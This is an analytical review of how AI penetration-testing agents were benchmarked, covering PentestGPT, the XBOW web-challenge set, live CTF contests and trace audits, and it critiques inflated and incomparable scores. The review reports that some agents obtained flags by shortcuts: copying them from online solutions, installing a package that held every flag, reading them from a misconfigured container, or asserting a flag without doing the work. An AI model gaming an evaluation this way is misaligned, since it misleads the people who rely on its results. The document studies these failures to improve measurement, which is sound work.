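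| Targets | Solved at least once in five attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy active machines | 4 of 5 (80%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Medium active machines | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| All active machines | 5 of 10 (50%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| picoMini contest challenges | 9 of 21 (43%) | 26 of 105 (25%) |

Best-of-five is a reasonable measure for some purposes. Deng and colleagues argue that real testers and CTF players can try again after a failure, and a flag leaves no doubt about which attempt worked. But extra attempts can raise a score a great deal, so a best-of-five score is not comparable with a single-attempt score. For example, a tool with a 20% chance of solving a machine on each independent attempt would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of solving it at least once in five.

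The paper is inconsistent about how many machines PentestGPT solved. The count is four in the introduction, five in the discussion of the results, and six in the bottom row of the results table. The table's individual rows support five. In the 2023 version, the discussion had "three easy and five medium", which would make eight.

The error also affects the reported cost. Deng and colleagues spent $131.50 on GPT-4 access and reported an average of about $21.90 per machine, dividing the total by six. Dividing by the five machines actually solved gives $26.30. The 2023 version described this as much cheaper than hiring human testers, but the figure leaves out the time of the person who carried out PentestGPT's instructions.

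The 2023 version also claimed that the result ranked PentestGPT among the top 1% of Hack The Box's more than 670,000 members, but gave no calculation. It listed how many members had solved each machine. For the five that PentestGPT solved, the figures range from 4,395 to 8,684, or roughly 0.7% to 1.3% of the membership. If the claim was based on these figures, it counted members who had never tried a machine as having failed to solve it. The 2024 version omits the claim.

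### The picoMini contest

The 2024 paper adds a trial on picoMini, a CTF contest with 21 challenges. PentestGPT solved nine of them at least once, and according to Deng and colleagues this placed it 24th among 248 teams.

The researchers must have run PentestGPT on the challenges, which anyone can still attempt online, after the contest and compared its score with the human teams' old results. The organiser's announcement, picoCTF's *picoMini by redpwn* (2021), dates the contest to 7–10 May 2021, almost two years before GPT-4 was available. The 248 teams were the original field, since ret2basic, in *picoMini by redpwn*, reports finishing 28th of 248 that year. The human teams had four days, but the paper mentions no time limit for PentestGPT.

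The level of the competition is also hard to judge. Only teams from American middle and high schools could win prizes, and successful high-school players wrote the challenges. But older students also took part, including Heinen, who describes in *picoMini by redpwn* coming sixth with a university team from Texas A&M.

PentestGPT's score is 1,500 out of a possible 4,200 points in the paper's introduction, but 1,400 in the results section. The nine challenges it solved add up to 1,400 points and all 21 add up to 5,600, so it earned a quarter of the available points. It solved none of the eight challenges worth more than 250 points.

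That score, too, counts a challenge as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. For example, PentestGPT received all 250 points for a web challenge called notepad that it solved once in five attempts. Weighting each challenge's points by its success rate gives an expected score of 720 for a single attempt at each, about half the reported total.

A later paper may also have misreported the contest result. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024), which retested PentestGPT with newer models, places the original among the top 10% of Hack The Box users. Neither version of the PentestGPT paper gives that figure for Hack The Box, but PentestGPT's rank of 24th out of 248 in picoMini is just inside the top 10%.

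### Had the models seen the solutions?

Many players publish walkthroughs of practice machines, so a language model's score may be inflated because it remembers a solution from training or finds one online during the test. This is called *contamination*. To guard against it, Deng and colleagues asked the models whether they knew each machine. They also stated in the 2024 paper that the benchmark's machines all dated from after 2021, too late for the OpenAI models' training data.

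Asking the model whether it already knows a machine is a weak check, because the model can be wrong about what it knows and may have learned a solution without associating it with the machine's name. A better check would be to give it the opening steps of a published walkthrough and see whether it continued with details it could not have guessed.

The statement about dates is wrong for at least one machine. The 2023 version lists Falafel in the benchmark, and Hack Liberty's *Falafel Writeup* dates the machine's release to February 2018. Solutions were online well before the cut-off. victomteng1997 (2020) published one, *htb walkthrough falafel for oswe practice*, in March 2020 and linked to another from June 2018.

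Carrier, the machine in the previous section's worked example, is just as old. 0xdf (2019), in *HTB*, gives its release date as 22 September 2018 and published a solution on 16 March 2019, the day Hack The Box retired it. The PentestGPT paper's reference for Carrier is also dated September 2018. Carrier is weaker evidence against the claim than Falafel because the paper does not explicitly place it among the 13 benchmark machines.

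Deng and colleagues were more careful in 2023, writing only that the benchmark *included* machines released after 2021. That wording allows for older machines such as Falafel, but the model could have seen solutions to those machines in its training data.

No model solved Falafel, so old solutions did not guarantee success. Contamination is less of a problem when comparing GPT-4 with and without the scaffold, because the training data was the same and memorised solutions would probably have raised both scores. It could have distorted the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more, if one model had memorised more than the other.

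picoMini fails the researchers' own test, because the contest took place in May 2021. Heinen published solutions to some of its challenges, including clutter-overflow, which PentestGPT solved in one of five attempts.

The ten active machines are better evidence because they carry the least risk of contamination. Deng and colleagues describe them as recent, and according to a Hugging Face post on *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, Hack The Box discourages players from publishing walkthroughs of active machines. PentestGPT solved five of the ten, compared with eight of the 11 easy and medium machines in the benchmark. With so few machines, the lower rate could reflect contamination in the benchmark, harder targets or chance. The researchers did not run plain GPT-4 on the active machines, so there is no way to tell from this trial how much the scaffold helped.

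## How did later projects score themselves?

Most of the open projects that followed PentestGPT tested themselves on the XBOW benchmark, a public set of 104 vulnerable web applications. Their reported scores rose from 46% in July 2025 to 99% in May 2026. But the developers gave their tools different information and different numbers of attempts, and some left out challenges that would not run. The scores therefore can't be used to rank the tools, and the highest ones leave almost no room to measure further progress.

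### How XBOW built the benchmark

XBOW sells an automated penetration tester. In 2024 it hired several penetration testing firms to build new vulnerable applications so that it could compare the product with human professionals. According to *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024), XBOW gave the firms a list of flaw types to cover and left the design to them. Each application contains one hidden flag. *XBOW CTF Lab*, by redpick, lists 45 of the challenges as easy, 51 as medium and eight as hard.

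XBOW then hired five testers and gave them 40 hours to solve as many challenges as they could. de Moor (2024) reports in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* that the most experienced tester, Federico Muttis, solved 85%, the same as XBOW's product. The next best solved 59%, and the five together solved 87.5%. Muttis did better than the product on the hardest challenges, and the product did better than all five testers on the rest.

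One expert scored 85% in 40 hours, an average of 23 minutes for each of the 104 challenges, so the score doesn't show the most an expert could do. XBOW, which had a product to sell, commissioned the challenges, hired the testers and ran the comparison. Waisman describes the benchmark as a baseline for improvement as well as measurement, so XBOW may have tuned its product on these challenges.

In November 2024 XBOW made the challenges public and invited other developers to use them. Few other benchmarks were available. David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, had planned to use the PentestGPT benchmark as well, but its repository was unavailable. The XBOW set was free, ran in isolated software containers and included a human score for comparison. It was also new, so the first models tested on it could not have learned the solutions in training. To keep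 the solutions out of later training data, XBOW added a *canary string*, a distinctive piece of text that helps AI companies find and exclude the files.

A flag proves that a tool obtained the string, but not how. In July 2025, a mistake in the test set-up let Cyber-AutoAgent open the target's container directly and read the flag without attacking the application. In *Cyber-AutoAgent v0.1.1 Benchmark 7-16-24*, westonbrown (2025) found six such cases and withdrew them. The scorer must also compare the answer with the real flag. One challenge contains a decoy, and 0sec's *the XBOW benchmark methodology and verification* (2026) describes a run in which the agent found the decoy, declared success and stopped. A check of the flag's format caught the error.

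### The reported scores

The table below includes four tools not yet mentioned. MAPTA is a research tool by David and Gervais, of University College London. deadend-cli is a single agent that runs from the command line. BoxPwnr, by Francisco Oca, is a framework for comparing models and strategies on hacking challenges. pwnkit is another open-source testing agent.

The scores for MAPTA, Shannon, PentestGPT 1.0, pwnkit and the first two versions of Cyber-AutoAgent come from their developers. Those for BoxPwnr, deadend-cli and the later Cyber-AutoAgent come from *Competitive Landscape* (2026), a comparison by pwnkit, a competitor. The PentestGPT v2 scores are as quoted in *Baselines Before Architecture* by Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026). A dash marks an unclear detail.

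| Project | Date | Underlying model | Solved | Source code? | Hints | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-AutoAgent 0.1.0 | July 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45 of 98 (45.9%) | No | – | One |
| Cyber-AutoAgent 0.1.1 | July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% of 104, corrected from 84 solved | No | – | One, plus six reruns |
| MAPTA | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 80 of 104 (76.9%) | No | Descriptions | One |
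| PentestGPT 1.0 | December 2025 | Claude | 90 of 104 (86.5%) | – | – | – |
| PentestGPT v2 | 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 85% | – | – | – |
| PentestGPT v2 | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | – | – | – |
| Cyber-AutoAgent, later version | By May 2026 | – | 88 of 104 (84.6%) | No | – | – |
| deadend-cli | By May 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | About 76 of 98 (77.6%) | – | – | – |
| Shannon Lite | By May 2026 | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku | 100 of 104 (96.2%) | Yes | Removed from the code | – |
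| BoxPwnr, best single model | By May 2026 | GLM-5 | 81.7% | – | – | – |
| BoxPwnr, pooled | By May 2026 | About ten configurations | 101 of 104 (97.1%) | – | – | About five per challenge |
| pwnkit, one model | May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 93 of 95 (97.9%) | No | Descriptions | – |
| pwnkit, pooled | May 2026 | Several | 103 of 104 (99.0%) | In some runs | Descriptions | Many |

*Cyber-AutoAgent v0.1.0 Benchmark Results 7-1-25* (westonbrown, 2025) gives the full results and an unusually frank analysis of the 53 failures. In 15 of them, the agent wrote a program with a syntax error, then wrote another program instead of fixing the first. In at least four, the agent seemed to have found the flag but the scoring program missed it, so the true score may have been higher than the reported 46%.

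westonbrown also corrected the second score within days. Taking six cases from 84 leaves 78, or 75%, so the withdrawn cases do not quite explain the revised figure of 74%. westonbrown credits the jump from 46% to 74% to a redesign of the agent, but the underlying model changed at the same time.

On the project's page, Deng and colleagues now describe PentestGPT's 86.5% score as a "historical research result" and warn that it does not guarantee the current agent's performance. They have also moved the program that ran the test out of the product. The December run cost an average of $1.11 per solved challenge, with a median of $0.42.

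### Source code and hints

Shannon and MAPTA were tested differently. Shannon reads an application's source code before attacking it, whereas MAPTA had access only to what a visitor to the website would see. Both setups are realistic, because a company testing its own software can supply the code, while an outside attacker usually has to work without it.

pwnkit's *XBOW Analysis* gives an example in which the difference decided the result. In the challenge "Too much trust", the username and password for a remote-login service are written into the application's code in a simple encoding. Every model that pwnkit's developers tried without the code failed. With the code, GPT-5.4 decoded the password, logged in and retrieved the flag in about a dozen turns. (A turn is one round of the loop in which the model acts and reads the result.) The developers concluded that the challenge was impossible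 without source access. That may be too strong, because FireCompass' *xben benchmark report* has a commercial agent solving all 104 challenges from the outside.

Results by type of flaw also suggest that source access helps. In *cross-site scripting*, an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in another visitor's browser, often by slipping past a filter. MAPTA solved 13 of these 23 challenges, and Shannon solved 22. In *blind SQL injection*, the attacker sends queries to a database but cannot see the results, and has to infer them from delays or small changes in the page. MAPTA solved none of these three challenges, and Shannon solved all three. Source access is probably not the whole explanation, because the tools also used different models, and Cyber-AutoAgent went from solving none of the three blind SQL injection challenges to solving two without source access.

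Unintended hints in the original applications also complicate the comparison. Some file names, for example, identify the flaw. An *insecure direct object reference*, or IDOR, is a flaw that lets a user open someone else's records by changing a number in a web address. ZeroPath's *Towards Actual SAST Benchmarks* describes an application with this flaw that has "IDOR Eats" in the title of every page. Any visitor can see the title, so it also helps tools that have no source code.

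Before testing Shannon, Keygraph removed such clues from all 104 applications, including those in comments, variable names, file names and page titles. This made Shannon's test harder than MAPTA's, but access to the source code made it easier. Keygraph's *Achieving 96.15% Success on a Hint-Free, Source-Aware XBOW Benchmark* states that comparisons with earlier scores are "not apples-to-apples", but it includes a chart comparing Shannon's score with earlier ones. Keygraph also published the cleaned benchmark, the complete logs and an explanation of each of the four failures. In one, Shannon found a flaw that lets an attacker load a file from another server, mistook it for one that exposes only local files, and tried the wrong attack.

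MAPTA received a short description of each challenge, which sometimes hinted at the flaw. David and Gervais withheld the benchmark's more explicit labels. XBOW also gave its own product the descriptions. pwnkit's developers call this standard practice and compare it to the briefing a client gives a tester.

### Pooled attempts

BoxPwnr's 97.1% pools the results of about ten combinations of model and strategy, with 527 recorded attempts. Its best single model, GLM-5, solved 85 of the 104 challenges (81.7%), and pooling added the other 16. As with best-of-five in the first PentestGPT paper, a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, but here the attempts came from different models. The pooled figure shows what someone could achieve by running all the combinations, but it is a poor guide to what BoxPwnr would do in one attempt.

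Giving the same agent even two attempts can raise its score noticeably. Dhakal and colleagues ran the coding agent Codex on the whole benchmark twice, using GPT-5 and no added security scaffold. It solved 70 challenges each time, but only 59 were the same. Including the 22 it solved in only one run gives a pooled score of 81. With so much variation between identical runs, BoxPwnr's one-challenge lead over Shannon would mean very little even if the tests had been the same.

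0sec had a similar experience when testing pwnkit on a single challenge. With one group of settings, the agent found the flag in eight turns, which suggested that those settings worked better. When the developers repeated the run with the same model and settings, the agent found nothing, and they dropped the idea.

pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026) warns that a tool with a 40% chance of success per attempt will appear to score 92% after ten attempts. In fact, ten independent attempts would give 99% (1 − 0.6¹⁰), and five are enough for 92%. The correct arithmetic makes the warning stronger.

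pwnkit's own headline score is hard to interpret for the same reason. The developers describe the 93 of 95 with GPT-5.4 as a "single-shot" result, meaning one attempt per challenge, but elsewhere in the documentation they write that pwnkit uses GPT-5.4 with three retries. They also put the cost at about $0.48 per run and $5.20 per flag. That is roughly 11 runs for every flag, whereas a tool that nearly always succeeded on its first attempt would need about one. The extra runs may have been experiments that the score leaves out, but the published figures do not settle it.

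FireCompass handled retries more clearly by reporting them separately. Its agent solved 100 challenges on the first pass and the remaining four when the company tried them again. Longer runs, like retries, can raise a score. Penetrify's *Benchmark · XBOW / XBEN* reports that the company's commercial agent missed one hard challenge in its fast mode, which takes about 13 minutes per target, and solved all 104 in its standard mode, which takes about 46 minutes.

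### Challenges that would not run

Many of the XBOW applications depend on old software that has since moved or disappeared from the internet. In April 2026 pwnkit's developers downloaded a fresh copy of the benchmark and found that 39 of the 104 challenges would not build. Of these, 36 failed because the makers of the Debian operating system had moved an old release to an archive, and the challenges still used its former address. David and Gervais had already repaired 43 challenges in 2025, and Dhakal and colleagues later repaired about 40.

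Some developers repair the faulty challenges themselves or use a public repaired copy, such as the one made by BoxPwnr's author. Others leave the faulty challenges out and calculate their score from the smaller total. The next table shows how much this can change a score.

| Test | Flags | Challenges counted | Score | Score out of 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-AutoAgent 0.1.0 | 45 | 98 | 45.9% | 43.3% |
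| deadend-cli | 76 | 98 | 77.6% | 73.1% |
| pwnkit, unrepaired benchmark | 45 | 65 | 69.2% | 43.3% |
| pwnkit, GPT-5.4 | 93 | 95 | 97.9% | 89.4% |
| Predator, single pass | 85 | 87 | 97.7% | 81.7% |

Deadend-cli scored slightly higher than MAPTA, 77.6% to 76.9%, but its score leaves out six challenges that MAPTA's includes. MAPTA solved 80 challenges and deadend-cli about 76. Deadend-cli would have reached 82 if it had solved all six, so it is impossible to tell from the published scores which tool was better.

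Assail's *Predator* (2026) reports three scores for the commercial agent Predator: 81.7% on the full benchmark, 97.7% on the challenges that ran, and a best-of score of 92.3%. The 97.7% is higher than BoxPwnr's 97.1%, although BoxPwnr collected 16 more flags. Assail labels each score, but someone who quotes only one could place Predator almost anywhere among the leading tools.

Neither way of counting is always right. A challenge that never started provides no evidence about the tool's ability, but the ones that fail to start are not a random sample. Most of the 39 that failed to start for pwnkit were built on old versions of Python, and many of those involved cross-site scripting, which was difficult for MAPTA. Leaving them out could therefore make the benchmark easier.

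Some tests use only part of the benchmark from the start. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) covers 30 challenges, which the researchers first solved by hand to see how far each agent got towards the solution. That is a good reason to use a smaller set, but the percentages are not comparable with scores on all 104 challenges. An early comparison by pwnkit's developers listed their tool's 70% on ten challenges beside other tools' scores on the full benchmark.

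pwnkit's record also shows how a score can move while the tool stays the same. The developers had published a pooled total of 96, plus a total of 91 for runs without source code. When they recounted from the saved records, the second figure came out as 22, because the counting program had skipped every batch of runs that ended in an error. Correcting this raised it to 74. By May 2026 it was 81, and the developers warned that it would keep changing, because the service that stores the records deletes them after 90 days. Few developers publish this much about their own mistakes, and other projects' totals may have similar problems that nobody has reported.

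After the April audit, pwnkit's developers suggested seven questions to ask about any XBOW score: which benchmark version the tester used, which exact copy, how many attempts each challenge received, how often a single attempt succeeded, which model the tool called and with what turn limit, which optional features were on, and what happened to challenges that did not build. Only a few of the scores above come with answers to most of these questions.

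### What a score near 100% means

By mid-2026 several developers had reported perfect scores. redpick reached 104 of 104 on 16 March, and FireCompass, Penetrify and *Mako* (2026) report the same score. These results show current agents can find and exploit all the flaws in the set, at least with enough time and attempts. In 2024 five professionals together had solved 87.5% of the set in their 40 hours.

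A benchmark that the best tools have nearly completed can no longer show which of them is better or whether they are still improving. A tool that solves 100 of the 104 challenges can gain at most four more, however much it improves. High scores are also no longer limited to penetration testing tools. Codex, running GPT-5.5 with no added security scaffold, solved 96 challenges in each of two passes, and 99 in at least one. XBOW (2026) wrote in April that, when testers supply source code, GPT-5.5 had "effectively killed our benchmark". XBOW keeps thousands of other challenges for its own use, so the remark may not refer to the public set. Despite its perfect score, Penetrify says that a benchmark score alone "means little today".

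Repeated use has probably made the benchmark easier too. Developers run their tools on the 104 challenges, study the failures, revise the tools and run them again. For example, pwnkit's developers wrote a set of instructions for cross-site scripting that they credit with solving two challenges. Some of these changes will help against any website, but others may help only on the benchmark.

Mako automates this process. The agent diagnoses a failure, writes a new tool to overcome it, checks the tool and tries again. Its developers stress that every flag came fresh from the running target. But Mako needed a median of seven turns per challenge overall and only two on the hard ones, which they attribute to tools that reduce the hardest challenges to a single call. Those tools probably fit the hard challenges closely, so Mako's score on 104 new challenges would be more informative.

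Contamination is also a growing risk. David and Gervais looked for published solutions in 2025 and found none. Since then, Keygraph has released step-by-step logs for all 104 challenges, and BoxPwnr also provides detailed traces, according to SourcePulse's *BoxPwnr*. Outsiders need such logs to check a claim, but later models may learn the solutions from them. Dhakal and colleagues planted a new random flag before every run so that a model could not repeat a memorised one. They acknowledge that a model might still remember how to solve the challenge.

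A perfect score would also leave much of a penetration test unmeasured. Each challenge is one small application with a flaw that the tester knows is there. A real test may involve many machines, defenders who respond and long searches where there is nothing to find. The XBOW set, like PentestGPT's first benchmark, has no harmless targets, so false alarms don't lower a tool's score.

### Faster than humans?

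Some developers also report how fast their tools are. De Moor contrasts the human testers' 40 hours with the 28 minutes that XBOW's product took, but 40 hours was the time the testers were allowed. XBOW's time for 104 challenges works out to one every 16 seconds, while MAPTA's quickest solution took 26 seconds, so XBOW almost certainly attacked many challenges at once. Running many copies is a real advantage of software, but it is different from solving a given problem faster than a person.

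Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues make a broader claim for CAI, which they timed against human participants on several kinds of CTF challenges rather than on the XBOW benchmark. They report that CAI was 11 times faster on average and up to 3,600 times faster on specific tasks, and that it cut the cost of testing by a factor of 156. The headline claim refers only to "humans" and doesn't indicate how skilled they were. A speedup over beginners would show less capability than the same speedup over experts like Muttis.

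The average speed ratio of 11 and the single ratio of 3,600 are compatible only under certain ways of averaging. If 11 were the mean of the ratios for each challenge, there would have to be at least 328 challenges, because with fewer, the 3,600 alone would push the mean above 11. More likely, 11 is the total time people took divided by the total time CAI took, so long tasks count most. For example, if CAI takes one second on a task that takes a person an hour, and one hour on a task that takes the person ten, the ratios are 3,600 and 10. In total, the person takes 11 hours and CAI takes about one, so CAI is about 11 times faster overall.

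The average is a better guide than the maximum to how much time a user might save, because the maximum ratio of 3,600 may come from a task that was trivial for a computer. A ratio of solving times also excludes any challenge the tool never solves, which matters for CAI because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that it had limitations in longer exercises and some types of challenge.

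## What did outside tests and audits find?

Outsiders have run live contests for AI hacking agents, retested PentestGPT under stricter rules and studied records of how agents obtained their flags. In the 2025 contests, agents beat most human teams but not the best. The studies found that flag counts overstate ability, partly because agents sometimes find a flag without attacking anything. There is much less evidence on how often the tools report flaws that don't exist.

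### Live contests in 2025

In a live contest, the organisers give every team the same new challenges and keep the score. New challenges rule out contamination, unless somebody leaks a solution during the event, and developers can't tune their tools on them beforehand. People could still help the tools during the contest, though, and each team decides how much to spend on models.

Alias Robotics entered CAI in five contests that year. For three of them, the result below comes from the company's own papers.

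| Contest | Registered teams | CAI's final place | Highest place during the event | Solved | Source of final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans, March | 403 | 20th | 6th | 19 of 20 challenges | Co-organiser |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March | 8,129 | 859th | 22nd | 20 of 62 challenges | Organiser of the AI track |
| Dragos, October | Over 1,200 | 6th | 1st | 32 of 33 or 34 challenges | Alias Robotics |
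| Pointer Overflow, September to November | 635 | 21st | 14th | 58 solves | Alias Robotics |
| NeuroGrid, November | 156 AI teams | 1st | 1st | 41 of 45 flags | Alias Robotics |

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI outperformed 99% of teams on average. The figure is based on the highest rank CAI reached during each contest, which is a generous measure because many teams have barely started in the first few hours.

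Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the AI vs Humans competition with Hack The Box. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code). *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 158 teams solved at least one challenge. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 human teams solved all 20, so CAI ranked directly behind them. The organisers had expected less from the AI teams and had set the difficulty so that an agent like Palisade's earlier one would solve about half the challenges.

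CAI's scaffold gave it little advantage in this contest, although Alias Robotics had spent about 500 hours developing it. Claude Code, which Palisade entered with just a prompt for CTF challenges, also solved 19 and finished one place behind CAI. Another entrant's agent solved 19 after 17 hours of development. The organisers disagree about how many agents did this well. Petrov and Volkov list four of seven, while Hack The Box counts five of eight. Anthropic, whose model Claude came 30th, also counts eight AI teams, so Petrov and Volkov may have left one out.

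The scaffold mattered more a week later at Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's large annual contest. Teams could solve every challenge in AI vs Humans on their own computers, but about two-thirds of those in Cyber Apocalypse required connecting to another machine. Palisade had not designed its Claude Code set-up for that, and the set-up solved five of the 62 challenges, while CAI solved 20. CAI finished in the top 11% of registered teams, or the top 22% of those that solved at least one challenge, although Alias Robotics had stopped it after three hours.

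#### The Dragos contest

Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, runs a 48-hour contest on protecting them. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI led between the seventh and eighth hours and finished sixth. That placing relies on Alias Robotics' account, because Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year* names only the top five teams. The paper counts 34 challenges, including one that nobody solved, while Dragos counts 33 and reports that three teams solved them all.

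People also helped CAI by fetching the challenges, submitting the flags and giving the agent minimal hints of their own. They took every official hint as well. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that the penalties for this lowered CAI's score, but Dragos deducted only one point per hint, and only for challenges in the two hardest categories. The deductions could still have moved CAI down two places, because the teams in fourth and fifth finished with 18,900 points, the same as CAI's total before deductions.

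Alias Robotics paused CAI after 24 hours. The pause probably made less difference than it seems, because CAI had solved nothing since hour 20 and had tried and failed to solve the two remaining challenges.

The company also reports that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the top five human teams did on average, but that average includes a team that took more than 20 hours. CAI was only about 3% faster than the fastest human team, which reached the mark roughly ten minutes later.

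The contest only partly tests the ability to break into systems. CAI earned almost a third of its points in forensics, the study of traces left by an attack. In one 400-point challenge, the flag was stored as readable text inside a program, and CAI found it with a simple text search.

#### NeuroGrid

NeuroGrid provides the best comparison between people and AI, because Hack The Box gave both groups the same 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but at only 1.69 times among the top 5%. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, the best human team solved all 36 and the best AI team solved 32.

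The groups were not random samples, and people who can set up a hacking agent may know more about security than the average entrant. Hack The Box also says the AI teams worked with human oversight, so their results do not show what the agents could do unaided.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI won among the AI teams with 41 of 45 flags. Help Net Security does not name the best AI team but reports that it missed four challenges, which is consistent with CAI's four missed flags.

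*Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) gives a fuller account of the fifth-placed entry. 0ca, who developed BoxPwnr, published records of most of the successful attempts. BoxPwnr solved 18 challenges, and the coding assistants Cursor, Claude Code and Codex solved another 12, one of them only partly. 0ca writes that none of this was manual, but describes the work with Cursor as "human-in-the-loop" and encouraged agents to try something new when they gave up. The result may understate what the models could do, because 0ca began with a free model to save money and turned to Codex only on the last day, when it solved two medium and two hard challenges.

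Later contests may be less useful for comparing AI with people. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents working alongside human members.

### The 2024 retest of PentestGPT

In 2024, researchers at Drexel University and an independent colleague retested the original PentestGPT with two newer models, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* describes the test, which used 13 VulnHub machines, of which seven were easy, four medium and two hard. The researchers used three public walkthroughs for each machine to divide the solutions into 152 tasks.

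Each model had one trial per machine. It got five attempts for most tasks and ten for the initial exploration. When it failed a task, the researchers gave it the correct command and result, then moved on. This let them score every task, whereas they understood that Deng and colleagues had stopped at the first failure.

| Type of task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 29 of 72 (40%) | 32 of 72 (44%) |
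| General techniques | 5 of 14 (36%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Exploitation | 11 of 44 (25%) | 17 of 44 (39%) |
| Privilege escalation | 7 of 22 (32%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| All tasks | 52 of 152 (34%) | 65 of 152 (43%) |

Neither model completed any machine without failing a task. In the original test, PentestGPT with GPT-4 solved eight of 13 machines and completed 76% of the sub-tasks. The machines, models and number of trials differed between the two tests, so the lower scores do not show that the first results were wrong.

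The retest also limited human help more strictly. Testers mostly copied commands and results, though they still operated graphical programs and could pick the right command when the model suggested several. The researchers doubted that the original tool had relied so little on its user. They noted that in a demonstration video, Deng worked out that a firewall was blocking the attack, picked out the useful part of a program's output, and wrote and ran an attack script without asking the tool. The video was not part of the original experiment, but it shows how easily a skilled operator can make up for a tool's failings.

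PentestGPT's memory was again a weakness because its modules considered only the last five exchanges. On one machine, GPT-4o had forgotten about the remote-login service by the time it obtained the password. GPT-4o also tended to persist with an approach after testers reported that it did not work.

The researchers then tested Llama on two of the machines with three additions: a running summary, a structured to-do list and a searchable collection of hacking advice. With all three, the number of completed tasks rose from nine to 14 out of 21. Each version had only one trial, so some of that gain may be chance.

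### Old challenges and new ones

Contamination is hard to measure directly because AI companies seldom publish their training data. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) instead compared agents' scores on old challenges with their scores in live contests. The old challenges came from NYU CTF Bench, which covers 2017 to 2023, and the new ones came from five contests in 2025. Lee and colleagues tested three models with two academic agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each combination had three attempts per challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt.

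The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges on average and 6.3% of the new ones. All six combinations of model and agent did better on the old set. Contamination could explain this, because solutions to many of the old challenges were online before the models' training data ended. But the new challenges may also have been harder. CTFtime, a website that tracks contests, gives broadly similar weights to the contests the two sets came from, but it doesn't rate single challenges. Lee and colleagues therefore call their analysis suggestive. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so an old benchmark may still be useful for comparing models even if it exaggerates their ability.

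They also gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, and its score on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. According to the logs, the agent copied the flag from the internet in 63 cases and followed a published solution in eight. In one case it installed the benchmark's package, which contained every flag. The rise amounts to 62 more solved challenges across the three models, fewer than the 71 cases of copying, so copying could account for the whole gain.

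The survey by He and colleagues lists these 71 cases as "memorization events", but the agent looked the answers up during the test. Blocking internet access would prevent such look-ups, but it would not stop an agent from using memorised solutions.

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues checked for memorisation by telling D-CIPHER not to use any earlier knowledge of the challenge. With two models, solved cases fell from 49 of 360 to 35. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model cannot reliably ignore what it has learned and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using legitimate knowledge.

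### How agents obtained their flags

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined how agents obtained each flag. They ran D-CIPHER with six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks, for a total of 1,435 attempts. After excluding 47 attempts they could not evaluate, they counted 1,056 recovered flags.

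Their method starts with the *trace*, the full record of an agent's actions and their results. A language model labels each action with a phase of penetration testing and a technique, then identifies the first action that actually attacked the target. Software finds where the flag first appeared. The solution counts as genuine only if the flag came from the target and appeared after an attack.

Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, judged every trace separately to limit bias towards models from their own family. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" verdicts and 86.7% of the verdicts that the agent had not demonstrated an attack. People also reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning.

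| How the agent obtained the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found it exposed, without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows are more worrying, since solving a puzzle by reasoning is a real skill. They cover 16.2% of the flags overall, but 31.0% on Cybench, a widely used set of professional-level challenges. In one Cybench case, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target, found the organisers' public solution on GitHub and copied the flag from it. On another benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the file it was meant to examine, described the challenge as "well-known" and gave the correct flag anyway.

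Remembered and looked-up flags were rare. Exposed flags, which result from how the challenge is built, were about nine times as common as the other two combined. Contamination may still have been significant, because the method checks whether there was an attack, not where the idea came from. If a model reproduced a published solution from its training data and carried it out step by step, the flag would count as genuine.

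Counting only flags from real attacks lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. (The paper gives these as percentages, but they match its totals only as percentage points.) The change also reordered the models, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings, where 1 would mean no change.

Milner and colleagues also looked for a check that did not need the full trace. A filter based on the command that produced the flag marked 29.0% of the unsupported cases but also 28.2% of the genuine ones, so it was almost useless. The same text search can be proper analysis in one challenge and a lucky find in another, as with CAI's 400-point flag in the Dragos contest.

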